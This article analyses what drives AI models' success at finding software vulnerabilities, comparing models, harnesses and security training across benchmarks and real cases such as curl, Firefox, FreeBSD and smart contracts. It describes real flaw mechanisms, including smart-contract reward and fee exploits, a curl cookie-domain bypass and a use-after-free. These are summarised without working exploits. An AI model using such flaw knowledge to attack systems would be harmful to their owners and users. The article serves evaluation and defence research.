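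Refusals could produce that pattern. If Sonnet 5 were as skilled as Sonnet 4.6 but refused some tasks of average difficulty, a refusal rate of 19% would explain its lower score for intended flaws, and 18% would explain its lower score for crashes. These rates are almost the same, as expected if refusals were the cause. In separate tests with Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused more legitimate cyber requests than Sonnet 4.6 did.

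But Anthropic ran CyberGym with its safeguards off. This removes the filters around the model, though it may not remove the model's own tendency to decline. A model that refused one task in five would also have lost points on OSS-Fuzz, where Sonnet 5 improved. Some of that improvement could come from the harness, since Anthropic marked part of the OSS-Fuzz comparison as using an older one. Rather than refusing CyberGym's tasks, Sonnet 5 might give up on them sooner. We would need the transcripts, not just the scores, to tell which of these happened.

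### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of attack material

To limit misuse, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material, not just practice tasks, from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

This is closer to a controlled experiment than the comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, because the first two scores belong to the same model with and without the material. The new model would have led its predecessor by 57.5 points with the material and led by 48 points without it, so it kept 83% of the gain.

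Percentage points understate the loss because progress is harder near the top of a test. The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Epoch AI's formula gives a fairer scale, since it implies that a model's capability rises linearly with the logarithm of its odds of success, ln(s / (1 − s)) for a score of s.

| Model | Score | Odds of success | Logarithm of the odds |
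|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% | 0.49 to 1 | −0.71 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without attack material | 81% | 4.3 to 1 | 1.45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with attack material | 90.5% | 9.5 to 1 | 2.25 |

On this scale, the full gain was 2.96, and removing attack material from training reduced it by 0.80, or 27%. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore came without that material. If the predecessor had itself trained on attack material, general progress mattered even more, because the new model outperformed it by a wide margin without such training.

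The result's relevance to discovery depends on the test and on what Moonshot removed. A hacking test that rewards completed attacks mainly measures exploitation, where the Claude results also leave more room for security training to matter. If Moonshot removed only attack guides, the model could still learn from advisories and patches, which are more useful for finding flaws. If the filter covered only the later, task-based part of training, the model would keep whatever it had learned from web text, so the result would measure the value of practice but not of knowledge. Keeping 73% of the gain after filtering all the training data would be much stronger evidence for general skill.

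## Changing the model or the harness while holding the other fixed

Comparing how much the model and the harness each contribute requires at least four tests, with two models each run in two harnesses on the same code and at the same cost. Published studies of vulnerability discovery come close to this design, but most leave out one of the four combinations or let the costs differ.

### How to read a two-by-two test

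Suppose a tester knows of 100 unpublished flaws in a program and gives each combination of model and harness a $1,000 budget to look for them. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Flaws found (invented numbers) | Simple harness | Elaborate harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Stronger model | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| Gain from the model | 30 | 14 | |

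The model effect is the average gain from switching to the stronger model, (30 + 14)/2 = 22 flaws. The harness effect is the average gain from switching to the elaborate harness, (20 + 4)/2 = 12 flaws. The interaction is the stronger model's harness gain minus the weaker model's, 4 − 20 = −16. It is negative because the elaborate harness helps the stronger model less. With no interaction, the stronger model would also have gained 20 flaws from the elaborate harness, for a total of 60.

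Companies often publish only two of the four results. A vendor might compare the weaker model in its own elaborate harness, which finds 30 flaws, with the stronger model in a simple harness, which finds 40. The harness effect partly cancels the model effect, so readers can't calculate either one from the 10-flaw gap.

Interactions are also hard to measure. If the four results varied independently, chance would produce an interaction of at least 16 flaws in either direction about 7% of the time. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a real crossed test outside security, in which four models each had to follow banking rules in five harnesses. One model ranked first in one harness and last in another, but even with 156 cases per combination, the evidence that harnesses affected the models differently was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

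Sometimes a tester can't run both models in both harnesses. When Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* compared models' code reviews, Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's own security harness.

### Four models with different instructions

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) came closest to a fully crossed test. Four models scanned about 150 files of a real program whose flaws were not yet public. Each model ran twice with each of eight versions of the instructions and background material.

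The minimal version contained only a request to find vulnerabilities. The engineered version added a table of flaw categories and advice on avoiding false reports. Another version also supplied a code graph, which shows which functions call each other and where outside data enters. Each cell in the results table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run, the share of reports that were false or unresolved, and the cost of a run.

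| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and code graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0; 10%; $100 | 86.5; 7%; $108 | 80.0; 5%; $107 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5; 18%; $6.40 | 91.5; 11%; $19.90 | 87.0; 18%; $5.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5; 13%; $13.30 | 71.5; 28%; $70.80 | 42.0; 29%; $24.10 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0; 32%; $0.12 | 21.0; 21%; $0.22 | 25.5; 33%; $0.25 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise the step from the first column to the last, where the percentage gain shrinks as the models get stronger, a clear negative interaction. The gain was 96% for Gemma, 38% for GLM, 20% for Composer and zero for GPT-5.5. The pattern is different for the engineered prompt alone, which added 8 findings for Gemma, 41 for GLM, 19 for Composer and 6.5 for GPT-5.5. Here GLM, the second-weakest model, gained most.

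A harness may help most when a model can follow its guidance but still needs it. Glazunov and Brand's Naptime results fit this idea for weak models, since GPT-3.5 Turbo gained very little from the harness. In another of Galea Curmi and Wilde's versions, querying the code graph was optional. GPT-5.5 queried it in every batch of files, and Gemma in only 6 of 64.

The engineered prompt gave GLM its large gain but made a run more than five times as expensive, and false or unresolved reports rose from about 5 per run to about 28. The same money would have paid for five runs with the minimal prompt. Those runs would have found many of the same flaws, so they might not have reached 71.5, but nobody tested this. Adding the code graph to the engineered prompt then cut GLM's findings by 41%, which shows that extra material can reduce how much a model finds.

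The comparison between models is weaker than the comparison between prompts, because GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, Composer in Cursor, and the other two in a minimal open-source agent. The experiment also varied only what the models read during the search and did not, for example, compare a harness that runs the code with one that doesn't.

Galea Curmi and Wilde repeated part of the test on 21 C and C++ files with known flaws. The code graph raised the number of flaws found from 17 to 19 for Composer, from 14 to 15 for GPT-5.5, from 8 to 10 for GLM and from 4 to 5 for Gemma. The weaker models did not gain more than the stronger ones.

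### The same model in Claude Code and OpenHands

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gave each attempt the same budget of up to $10, with a limit of 90 minutes. The benchmark uses old flaws from OSS-Fuzz projects. The agent gets the code but no description of the flaw, and has to find an input that crashes the program, then write a patch.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a crash in 18.1% of 615 tasks when it ran in Claude Code, and in 9.3% when it ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Opus 4.5, a stronger and more expensive model, found a crash in 24.9% of the tasks in Claude Code. Changing the harness therefore made a difference of 8.8 percentage points, and changing the model made a difference of 6.8. There is no result for Opus 4.5 in OpenHands, so we can't tell whether the worse harness would lower the stronger model's rate by less.

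Shi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the harnesses read code. OpenHands often loaded whole files, which used up the budget and filled the model's working memory. Claude Code searched for particular terms and read only the lines around them.

The effect of changing the model depended heavily on the budget. The next table shows how often each model, running in Claude Code, completed the whole job of finding a crash, fixing it and passing the project's tests.

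| Budget per task | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| $2 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| $5 | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| $10 | 10.6% | 19.2% |

The cheaper model looks nearly three times as good as the expensive one at a $2 budget, but the expensive one looks almost twice as good at $10 and reached 34.1% without a cost limit. The choice of budget could therefore reverse the models' ranking in a crossed test, so it is best to run the test at several budgets.

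Switching to a newer model helped more than changing the harness had. On an expanded set of 920 tasks with the same limits, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code found crashes in 39.7% of tasks, about 15 points more than Opus 4.5 on the smaller set. GPT-5.4 in Codex found crashes in 67.9%.

Other comparisons on CyberGym, the source of some of these tasks, show large harness effects. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym* lists GPT-5 at 60.2% in a harness called SageAgent and 39.4% in OpenHands, even though the OpenHands entry used a higher reasoning setting. In the small test by Lu, Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved twice as many tasks in one harness as in either of two others. These gaps show that a wasteful harness can halve a model's results, but they are weaker evidence that an elaborate harness does much better than a good simple one.

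### Can public models repeat Mythos Preview's finds?

Three security companies tried to reproduce Anthropic's published results with models that anyone could use. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in opencode, an open-source programming agent. Fort ran AISLE's nano-analyzer on whole operating-system kernels as well as on known flaws. Becker and Martin's *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System* (2026) tested Xint Code, a commercial scanner from Theori, which came third in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

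| | Vidoc Security | Fort | Becker and Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, separately | GPT-5.4-nano for the kernel scans, six models on known flaws | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 together |
| Code shown | The file with the flaw, with access to the rest | Every source file in turn | The part of the project with the flaw |
| Hints | The file | General guidance on C and C++ memory errors | The part of the project |
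| Runs | Three per model and flaw | One scan per kernel, usually three runs per model on known flaws | Not published |
| Cost | Under $30 per file | Under $100 for everything | Not published |
| False positives | Not counted | Hundreds of FreeBSD reports left after filtering, 30 to 40 reviewed | Not published |
| Product for sale | Vidoc | AISLE's commercial system | Xint Code |

In Vidoc's test, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw and a certificate flaw in the encryption library Botan in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg or wolfSSL, another encryption library.

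Both models used the same harness, so the OpenBSD result is evidence of a model effect. It isn't conclusive, because if the models were equally able and half of the six runs succeeded, a split this clean would still happen one time in ten. Opus 4.6's consistency is more striking. Anthropic released that model before OpenBSD's fix was public, and it found the 27-year-old flaw every time it was given the right file. Much of the difficulty of the original search may therefore have been reaching that file and paying to search all the others.

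Cost is a serious obstacle to scanning the remaining files with Vidoc's method. FreeBSD's kernel directory has roughly 35,000 files, so scanning them all at up to $30 each could cost as much as $1.05 million. Fort scanned the same directory in ten hours, as part of a weekend's work that cost under $100. FreeBSD's NFS maintainer confirmed a bug from that scan, and the security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old.

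Fort's tests on known flaws hold the harness fixed and vary the model. In three runs on each of three flaws, GPT-5.4 found the flaw all nine times and GPT-5.4-nano five times. The small model costs less than a tenth as much per token, so at equal cost it would probably find all three flaws. But the choice of flaws favoured small models. GPT-5.4-nano had discovered one of the three, and Fort picked another because the scanner detected it more reliably than AISLE's other OpenSSL finds. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of those 15 OpenSSL flaws. Fort also reported no test on OpenBSD's SACK flaw, where cheap models had differed most.

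Becker and Martin criticised AISLE's earlier tests on isolated functions for leaving out the hardest parts of a real search. Xint Code matched all four of the Anthropic findings they tested, though they call one match only probable, and it reported twelve other vulnerabilities. They rate eleven of these as high severity in their summary but only nine in their list. They asked for full transparency from anyone making such claims, but did not publish the cost, number of runs or false-positive rate.

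Xint Code identified FFmpeg's slice-number flaw using the same two models that fell short in Vidoc's test. The harness looks like the reason they found this hard flaw, but Xint Code used the models together and may have made many more attempts, so the extra success could have come from spending more on the search.

### How splitting the code can give away the answer

Once a flaw is public, a tester can reveal its location to the model by choosing which code to show. The file with the FreeBSD flaw has 1,653 lines, and the faulty function takes up about 58 of them. Sending the model only those lines removes more than 96% of the file and most of the model's chances to pick the wrong function.

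Where the tester splits the file also matters. The OpenBSD crash involves one piece of code that deletes the last gap and another, further down, that adds a new one. A tester who doesn't know where the flaw is could separate the two pieces and hide it, but a tester who knows would keep them together.

Vidoc avoided this part of the problem. The model being tested divided the file into pieces without knowing where the flaw was, and a separate agent then examined each piece. The FreeBSD function was piece 30 of 42. But Vidoc had chosen the file because of the published flaw, and it did not report how many false alarms came from the other 41 pieces.

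*Will It Mythos?*, a benchmark that also tells the model which file to review, defends this by arguing that auditors normally review files one at a time. That is reasonable for measuring whether a model recognises a flaw. A test of a whole search must also include the cost of running the model on every other file and the false reports from those files. Running the same procedure on repaired code, as AISLE did, is a useful check.

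### Systems that combine several models

Microsoft's MDASH runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. Some agents look for flaws, others argue for and against each finding, and a last group tries to trigger the flaw. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) credits the system with helping to find 16 new Windows vulnerabilities. MDASH also found all 21 flaws planted in a private test driver, with no false positives. Microsoft concluded that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input".

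The evidence doesn't establish this, because Microsoft published no results for any of the models in a simple harness on the same code. MDASH also found 34 of 35 past flaws in two Windows components, but its designers had built its agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches. Microsoft did not say whether it had excluded the 35 test cases from that material. If it had not, the harness contained some of the answers.

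On CyberGym, MDASH scored 88.45%, against 83.1% for the next entry. The scoring rule can matter more than a lead of that size. In Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, a later version of the system has three scores:

- 96% if any crash counts
- 90.4% if at least one of its inputs has to trigger the intended flaw
- 86.3% if it has to choose a single input to submit.

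*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) found a similar problem in another set of results, where the pass rate fell from 85.3% to 78.8% when only inputs that triggered the intended flaw counted.

In the later version, Microsoft also changed the models inside one harness. It assigned up to 90% of the tasks to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model trained for security, and the hardest to GPT-5.4. According to Suleyman and Gallot, this halved the cost compared with Microsoft's previous best combination of models. A small specialist model can evidently handle most of the routine tasks, which suggests that security training contributes as well as the harness, but Microsoft still needed a larger general model for the hardest ones.

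Using several models may also help because they find different flaws. In a separate benchmark of 24 combinations of model and agent, Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 vulnerabilities. The best combination found 160, and 38 of the 265 were found by only one model. But the total came from 48 runs and the 160 from two, so part of the advantage of combining models comes from repetition. A fair test would spend the same amount on several models as on repeated runs of one.

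### Do stronger models need less of a harness?

Results from ordinary programming suggest that the choice of harness matters less with stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on a standard set of software repairs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, success rates ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. With the much stronger Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, they ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. Scores near the top have less room to vary, but that does not explain all of the narrowing, because the gap in the odds of success also shrank. The odds with the best harness were about 2.3 times those with the worst for the older model, and about 1.3 times for the newer ones. The survey also covers fewer harnesses for the newer models, which narrows the range.

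*Beyond the Model* (2026) found that an elaborate harness's lead over a minimal one fell from about 6 points to 2.67 across successive Qwen models. In another model family, the lead did not shrink smoothly.

Exploit building offers a similar hint. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported scores on ExploitBench's 16-point scale with and without coaching during the attempt. Without coaching, Mythos Preview's score fell only from 9.90 to 9.55, while GPT-5.5's fell from 5.51 to 4.30. But GPT-5.5's lower score also came from a different harness, Codex.

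One likely reason is that developers now train models to do things that harnesses once handled, such as planning, recovering from mistakes and deciding when to stop. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) proposes this as a hypothesis for machine-learning tasks. It would explain why GPT-5.5 gained little from Galea Curmi and Wilde's extra instructions.

Some parts of a harness are harder to move into the model. A model can learn to plan a search, but it still needs a way to run the program and detect a crash. After testing Mythos Preview, the security company XBOW called it a major advance at finding possible flaws, especially with source code (Ziegler 2026, *Mythos for Offensive Security*). But Ziegler described a model as "a brain without a body", and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that XBOW found Mythos Preview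 less strong at validating exploits.

### Do harness gains survive a new model?

In *MetaVul*, Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) held Opus 4.6 fixed while a program repeatedly rewrote the instructions around it, keeping the versions that were best at telling flawed functions from repaired ones. A pair counted only if the model flagged the flawed function and cleared the repaired one. On 430 new pairs, the improved harness raised Opus 4.6's score by 8.4 points and, without further changes, Opus 5's by 14.7 points.

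The gain was therefore larger on the newer model, the opposite of what we would expect if stronger models always needed less help. The gains on other models were also irregular. Harnesses carried over from other models added 7.9 points for the small GLM-4.7 Flash but only 4.7 for GPT-OSS-120B.

Ceka and colleagues gave the model one function at a time, with no tools and no access to the rest of the program, so the test covers judging whether a function is flawed but not searching a program for flaws. They also reported the best result among the harnesses that had done well in development, which makes the gains look slightly larger. The harnesses produced fewer false alarms partly because they flagged fewer functions, so they also missed more real flaws.

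Microsoft says that MDASH's customers keep the benefit of their settings and plugins when a new model arrives, but it has published no before-and-after test. XBOW, by contrast, had to rewrite its prompts before it saw Opus 4.7's improvement over earlier models, according to Galea Curmi and Wilde.

The gains most likely to last come from facts that aren't in public training data, because even a more intelligent model would still have to learn them elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, used its knowledge of a Windows component's private file format to write a plugin that builds valid test files for that component. Axios reported that Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30% with Mythos and other recent models, and that the rate fell as the company trained them on the systems they were searching.

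## Unfamiliar code and bugs that do not crash

Most results so far come from popular open-source programs in C or C++, often with AddressSanitizer to confirm memory errors. A general skill at reading code should also work on programs unlike those in the training data, and on flaws that no crash oracle can confirm. These are separate tests, because a private Windows driver can contain ordinary memory errors, and a well-known open-source tool can send the wrong person's password without a memory error.

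### Schneier's argument about training data

Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that language models do best on software resembling their training data, such as major browsers, the Linux kernel and popular web frameworks. They expected Mythos Preview to be weakest on industrial control systems, the firmware built into medical devices, custom financial software and older embedded systems.

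They gave no test results, and the argument is stronger for some flaws than for others. If the software in a hospital's infusion pump copies a network message into an array that is too small, the mistake looks much the same as it would in FreeBSD. But if the pump accepts a dose ten times too high, a model must know what a safe dose is to recognise the error. Unfamiliar code should therefore handicap a model more with logic errors than with memory errors.

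Counting the flaws a model finds in such software wouldn't answer the question. One reader of the essay objected that industrial, medical and banking software is typically very insecure, so even a model that understands it poorly might find many flaws. A fair test would involve planting equally difficult flaws in familiar and unfamiliar programs.

Schneier and Lie also warned that an attacker who knows the field could supply the knowledge the model lacks. Palo Alto Networks' experience fits this, since its false positives fell as it trained models on the systems it was using them to search.

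### Closed-source programs and a private driver

Companies that keep their source code private usually ship only the compiled program, often without the names of functions and variables. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from such programs. Agents then looked for flaws in the reconstruction and checked suspected flaws against the compiled program. The researchers reported finding flaws this way in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and in phone firmware, where the flaws let them take full control of the device.

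The first stage partly addresses Schneier and Lie's point, because it turns unfamiliar machine code into something closer to ordinary source code. However, some closed-source software is already familiar, since most closed-source browsers use open-source engines and many phones run the Linux kernel. Carlini and colleagues also did not name the programs or give a success rate, because none of the flaws had a public patch yet.

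Microsoft has tested its MDASH system on StorageDrive, a private driver whose code models are unlikely to have read. The driver had never been public, and MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws*. Microsoft uses StorageDrive to interview security researchers, according to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*.

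This makes it unlikely that the system was recalling the driver, but the planted flaws were standard ones, such as using memory after releasing it, mishandling integers and failing to check requests from other programs. Windows drivers also follow conventions that a model can learn from public examples. The test is good evidence that the system can handle new code of a familiar type. Even for such code, finding 21 out of 21 flaws is compatible with a true detection rate of about 87%, because a system with that rate would do so about one time in 20.

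Companies in Project Glasswing have also searched their own software. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Some of that code is presumably private. But Cloudflare's engineers know their own systems and could guide the search, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do without them.

None of these tests covers industrial control systems or medical firmware, the hardest cases on Schneier and Lie's list.

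### Smart contracts

Smart contracts differ more from C programs. They are programs that run on a blockchain and automatically handle trades, loans and transfers of digital money. Their flaws are often mistakes in the rules about who may take the money, so there may be no memory error to detect.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent got a contract's source code, a simulated copy of the blockchain and an hour to work. It succeeded if its exploit increased its balance by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. This threshold stopped agents from passing with tiny trading profits.

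| Contracts | Models | Exploited by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| All 405 | Ten, with eight attempts each | 207 (51%) |
| 34 attacked after the models' training data ended | Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 19 (56%) |

The contracts came from a public archive of working exploits, so the models may have memorised some answers. They did not do much worse on the 34 later contracts, which suggests that memory was not the main reason for their success, although the later contracts may have been easier or repeated mistakes from older ones. A model has to find a flaw before it can exploit it, so the discovery rates must be at least as high as the exploitation rates.

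In October 2025, the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two zero-days. In one contract, the developers had forgotten to make a function read-only, so each request to estimate a user's rewards also credited the user with tokens. In the other, anyone could collect a token's trading fees if its creator had not named a recipient. Searching all the contracts with GPT-5 cost $3,476, and the two exploits earned $3,694 in the simulation. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

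These results are good evidence that the skill extends beyond C and memory errors, but smart contracts are only partly unfamiliar, because their source code is often public, as are many past attacks on them. Epoch AI has since recorded a score of 100% for Mythos Preview, based on Anthropic's statement that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. Because the score is perfect and the answers are public, the benchmark can no longer show how much of the newer model's success is due to skill.

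### Logic bugs

Carlini and colleagues describe a logic bug as a gap between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. A login bug that lets in the wrong person doesn't violate memory safety, so a crash oracle won't detect it.

Two flaws that curl fixed in June 2026 are typical. The first involves .netrc, a file where users store their passwords for different sites. If the file contained Alice's password for example.com but not Bob's, and someone asked curl to connect as Bob, curl could use Alice's password, according to OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026).

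The second involves cookies, small pieces of data that a website asks a browser or a tool like curl to store and send back. A site at example.co.uk must not set a cookie for the whole of co.uk, because curl would then send it to unrelated sites. To prevent this, curl checked cookies against a list of shared domains. Stenberg explains on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the check failed if the site's name and the shared domain both ended in a dot, as in "co.uk.", so curl accepted the cookie.

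Spotting either flaw requires knowing what the program is supposed to do. Models have an advantage over fuzzers because they can read comments, documentation and protocol standards, and compare them with the code. But a model can also get the intended behaviour wrong, and a crash oracle can't reveal that mistake.

Some logic bugs can be checked automatically. SCONE-bench checks the agent's balance, and a harness could test a login function by trying to log in without a password. But somebody has to state the rule first, and the rule for how curl should handle a trailing dot is much less obvious than the rule that a login requires a password.

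Carlini and colleagues reported several kinds of logic flaw from Mythos Preview:

- **Cryptography libraries:** mistakes in the code for TLS, SSH and AES-GCM, which protect internet connections and data. Some let an attacker forge certificates (the digital documents that prove a website's identity) or decrypt messages.
- **Web applications:** ways to log in without a password or second factor, to become an administrator, or to delete other people's data.
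- **The Linux kernel:** a place where the kernel deliberately reveals one of its own memory addresses, which helps an attacker get round a defence that hides them.

Most of these were still secret in April. Anthropic has since disclosed a certificate flaw in wolfSSL, which is used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that could make a fake bank website look genuine. wolfSSL's developers have patched the flaw (CVE-2026-5194). Some certificate flaws seem much harder to identify than others, since the public models in Vidoc Security's tests always found the one in Botan but never fully identified the one in wolfSSL.

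Finding one flaw in Firefox required judgement about which data to trust. Firefox handles web pages in restricted processes so that an attacker who takes over one of them can't control the whole browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the flaw, which let a restricted process send any image to the privileged main process for decoding. This does no harm by itself, but it would let an attacker use any bug in the image decoder to escape the restrictions. Mozilla noted that this kind of reasoning is difficult to automate.

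The best evidence on how common such finds are comes from curl. As of November 2026, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities that year, and judged that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of them. The other 67 (83%) were other kinds of mistakes. Stenberg also wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. So people using models are finding many flaws that aren't memory errors, though it's unclear how much the people contributed.

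### False positives without a crash oracle

Running the program can disprove a false report of a memory error, because the report is a claim about what the code does. A report of a logic bug can describe the code accurately and still be wrong about what the code should do. In May 2026, Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. Three were false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Another was a real bug but not a vulnerability.

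It therefore helps to count separately how many reports described a real bug and how many described a vulnerability.

| Reports | Evidence with the report | Real bug | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox, 112 reports | Crash confirmed by AddressSanitizer | 112 (100%) | 22 (20%) |
| Mythos Preview on curl, May, 5 reports | Source code inspection | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |
| Anthropic's scanner on curl, November, 45 reports | Test that reproduces the behaviour | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) |

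The November figures are Stenberg's final count, one vulnerability fewer than his interim total. The 22 Firefox vulnerabilities are those Mozilla fixed in one release, so the true share may be higher. Five reports are too few for a reliable rate.

Reproducible tests seem to remove most false claims about what the code does, whether or not the program crashes. They help much less in judging whether a bug matters for security. Of the 45 reports in November, 36 described ordinary bugs. One got the correct behaviour backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Few of the reports counted as vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently begun to reject more of the least serious issues.

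Anthropic's overall figures are higher. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical severity. They judged 90.6% to be valid, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Neither this count nor the 94.2% on Anthropic's later dashboard separates memory errors from logic bugs, so the false-positive rate for logic bugs alone is unknown.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Memory errors are easier to rate than logic bugs. Mozilla gives a flaw a high rating if AddressSanitizer reports certain symptoms, without checking whether anyone could build an exploit. A logic bug has no such symptoms, so someone has to work out what an attacker could gain from it.

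### What the curl results show

Stenberg estimates that AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in the eight to ten months before Mythos Preview scanned it. Mythos Preview's scan of 178,000 lines found one low-severity vulnerability and about twenty ordinary bugs, but no memory errors.

Stenberg saw no advance in Mythos Preview over the earlier tools. It may be no better than they were, or they may have left very little for it to find. He pointed out that the first tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones.

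The next release showed that curl still had more than a few bugs. In June, curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 low, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. AISLE had found six of them and Mythos Preview one, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*. One of the 18 had been in curl for 25 years, so it was there for Mythos Preview to find in May, and many of the others probably were too.

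This doesn't show that Mythos Preview is worse than AISLE's system. AISLE had been working on curl for months, whereas the May result came from a single scan run by someone outside the project. The method also differed from Anthropic's usual one. The scan's notes describe agents reading files in parallel and then checking each suspicion against the source code, but don't mention running curl to test them. The notes also describe curl as one of the most thoroughly tested C programs in existence and a find in its core code as unlikely, an expectation that may lead a model to stop looking too soon.

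One vulnerability is also too small a sample to measure skill. If the number of vulnerabilities found per scan varies randomly around some average, a single find is compatible with an average anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 (a 95% interval), so a weak system and an excellent one could both produce this result. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, described a similar yield from a security engineer at Trail of Bits, who spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. That search produced 22 issues, one of which was a confirmed vulnerability.

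Later finds in curl confirm that a nearly empty scan is weak evidence that few flaws remain. After Mythos and Codex Security found nothing in August, AISLE found six more vulnerabilities. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much more serious one, found with the company's new scanner. After an interrupted upload, curl could keep using memory it had already released, and in rare conditions a malicious server could use this to run its own code. Stenberg called it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, although he thought an attack would usually just crash the program.

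The flaw was a memory error in a project that had used fuzzers for years, the kind of find that made Mythos Preview famous. But Anthropic hasn't said which model the scanner uses, so a better model, a better harness or more runs could explain why it found a flaw that earlier searches had missed.

### No new kinds of bug

Mythos Preview did much better on Firefox, where it found hundreds of flaws. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that it had found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and the model can't. It had also seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla doubts that future models will discover entirely new kinds of bug, because people design software like Firefox in modules that they can understand. Stenberg likewise wrote that AI tools find new examples of familiar errors.

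One of the Firefox bugs the model found is a familiar kind of mistake and closely resembles the slice-number flaw in FFmpeg. It let a table with more than 65,535 rows overflow a 16-bit field, and fuzzers had missed it for years.

The absence of new kinds of flaw is weak evidence for either security training or general skill. A model that learned from past flaws would find more of the same kinds, but so would a model with strong general skill, because programmers keep making the same mistakes. Human experts also mostly find known kinds of flaw.

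Mozilla's search method also made a new kind of flaw less likely to appear. Its early experiments, in which GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, produced too many false positives to be practical. Mozilla's later harness required the model to produce a test case for every bug. This removes a lot of speculation, but it could also remove a real flaw that nobody yet knows how to test for.
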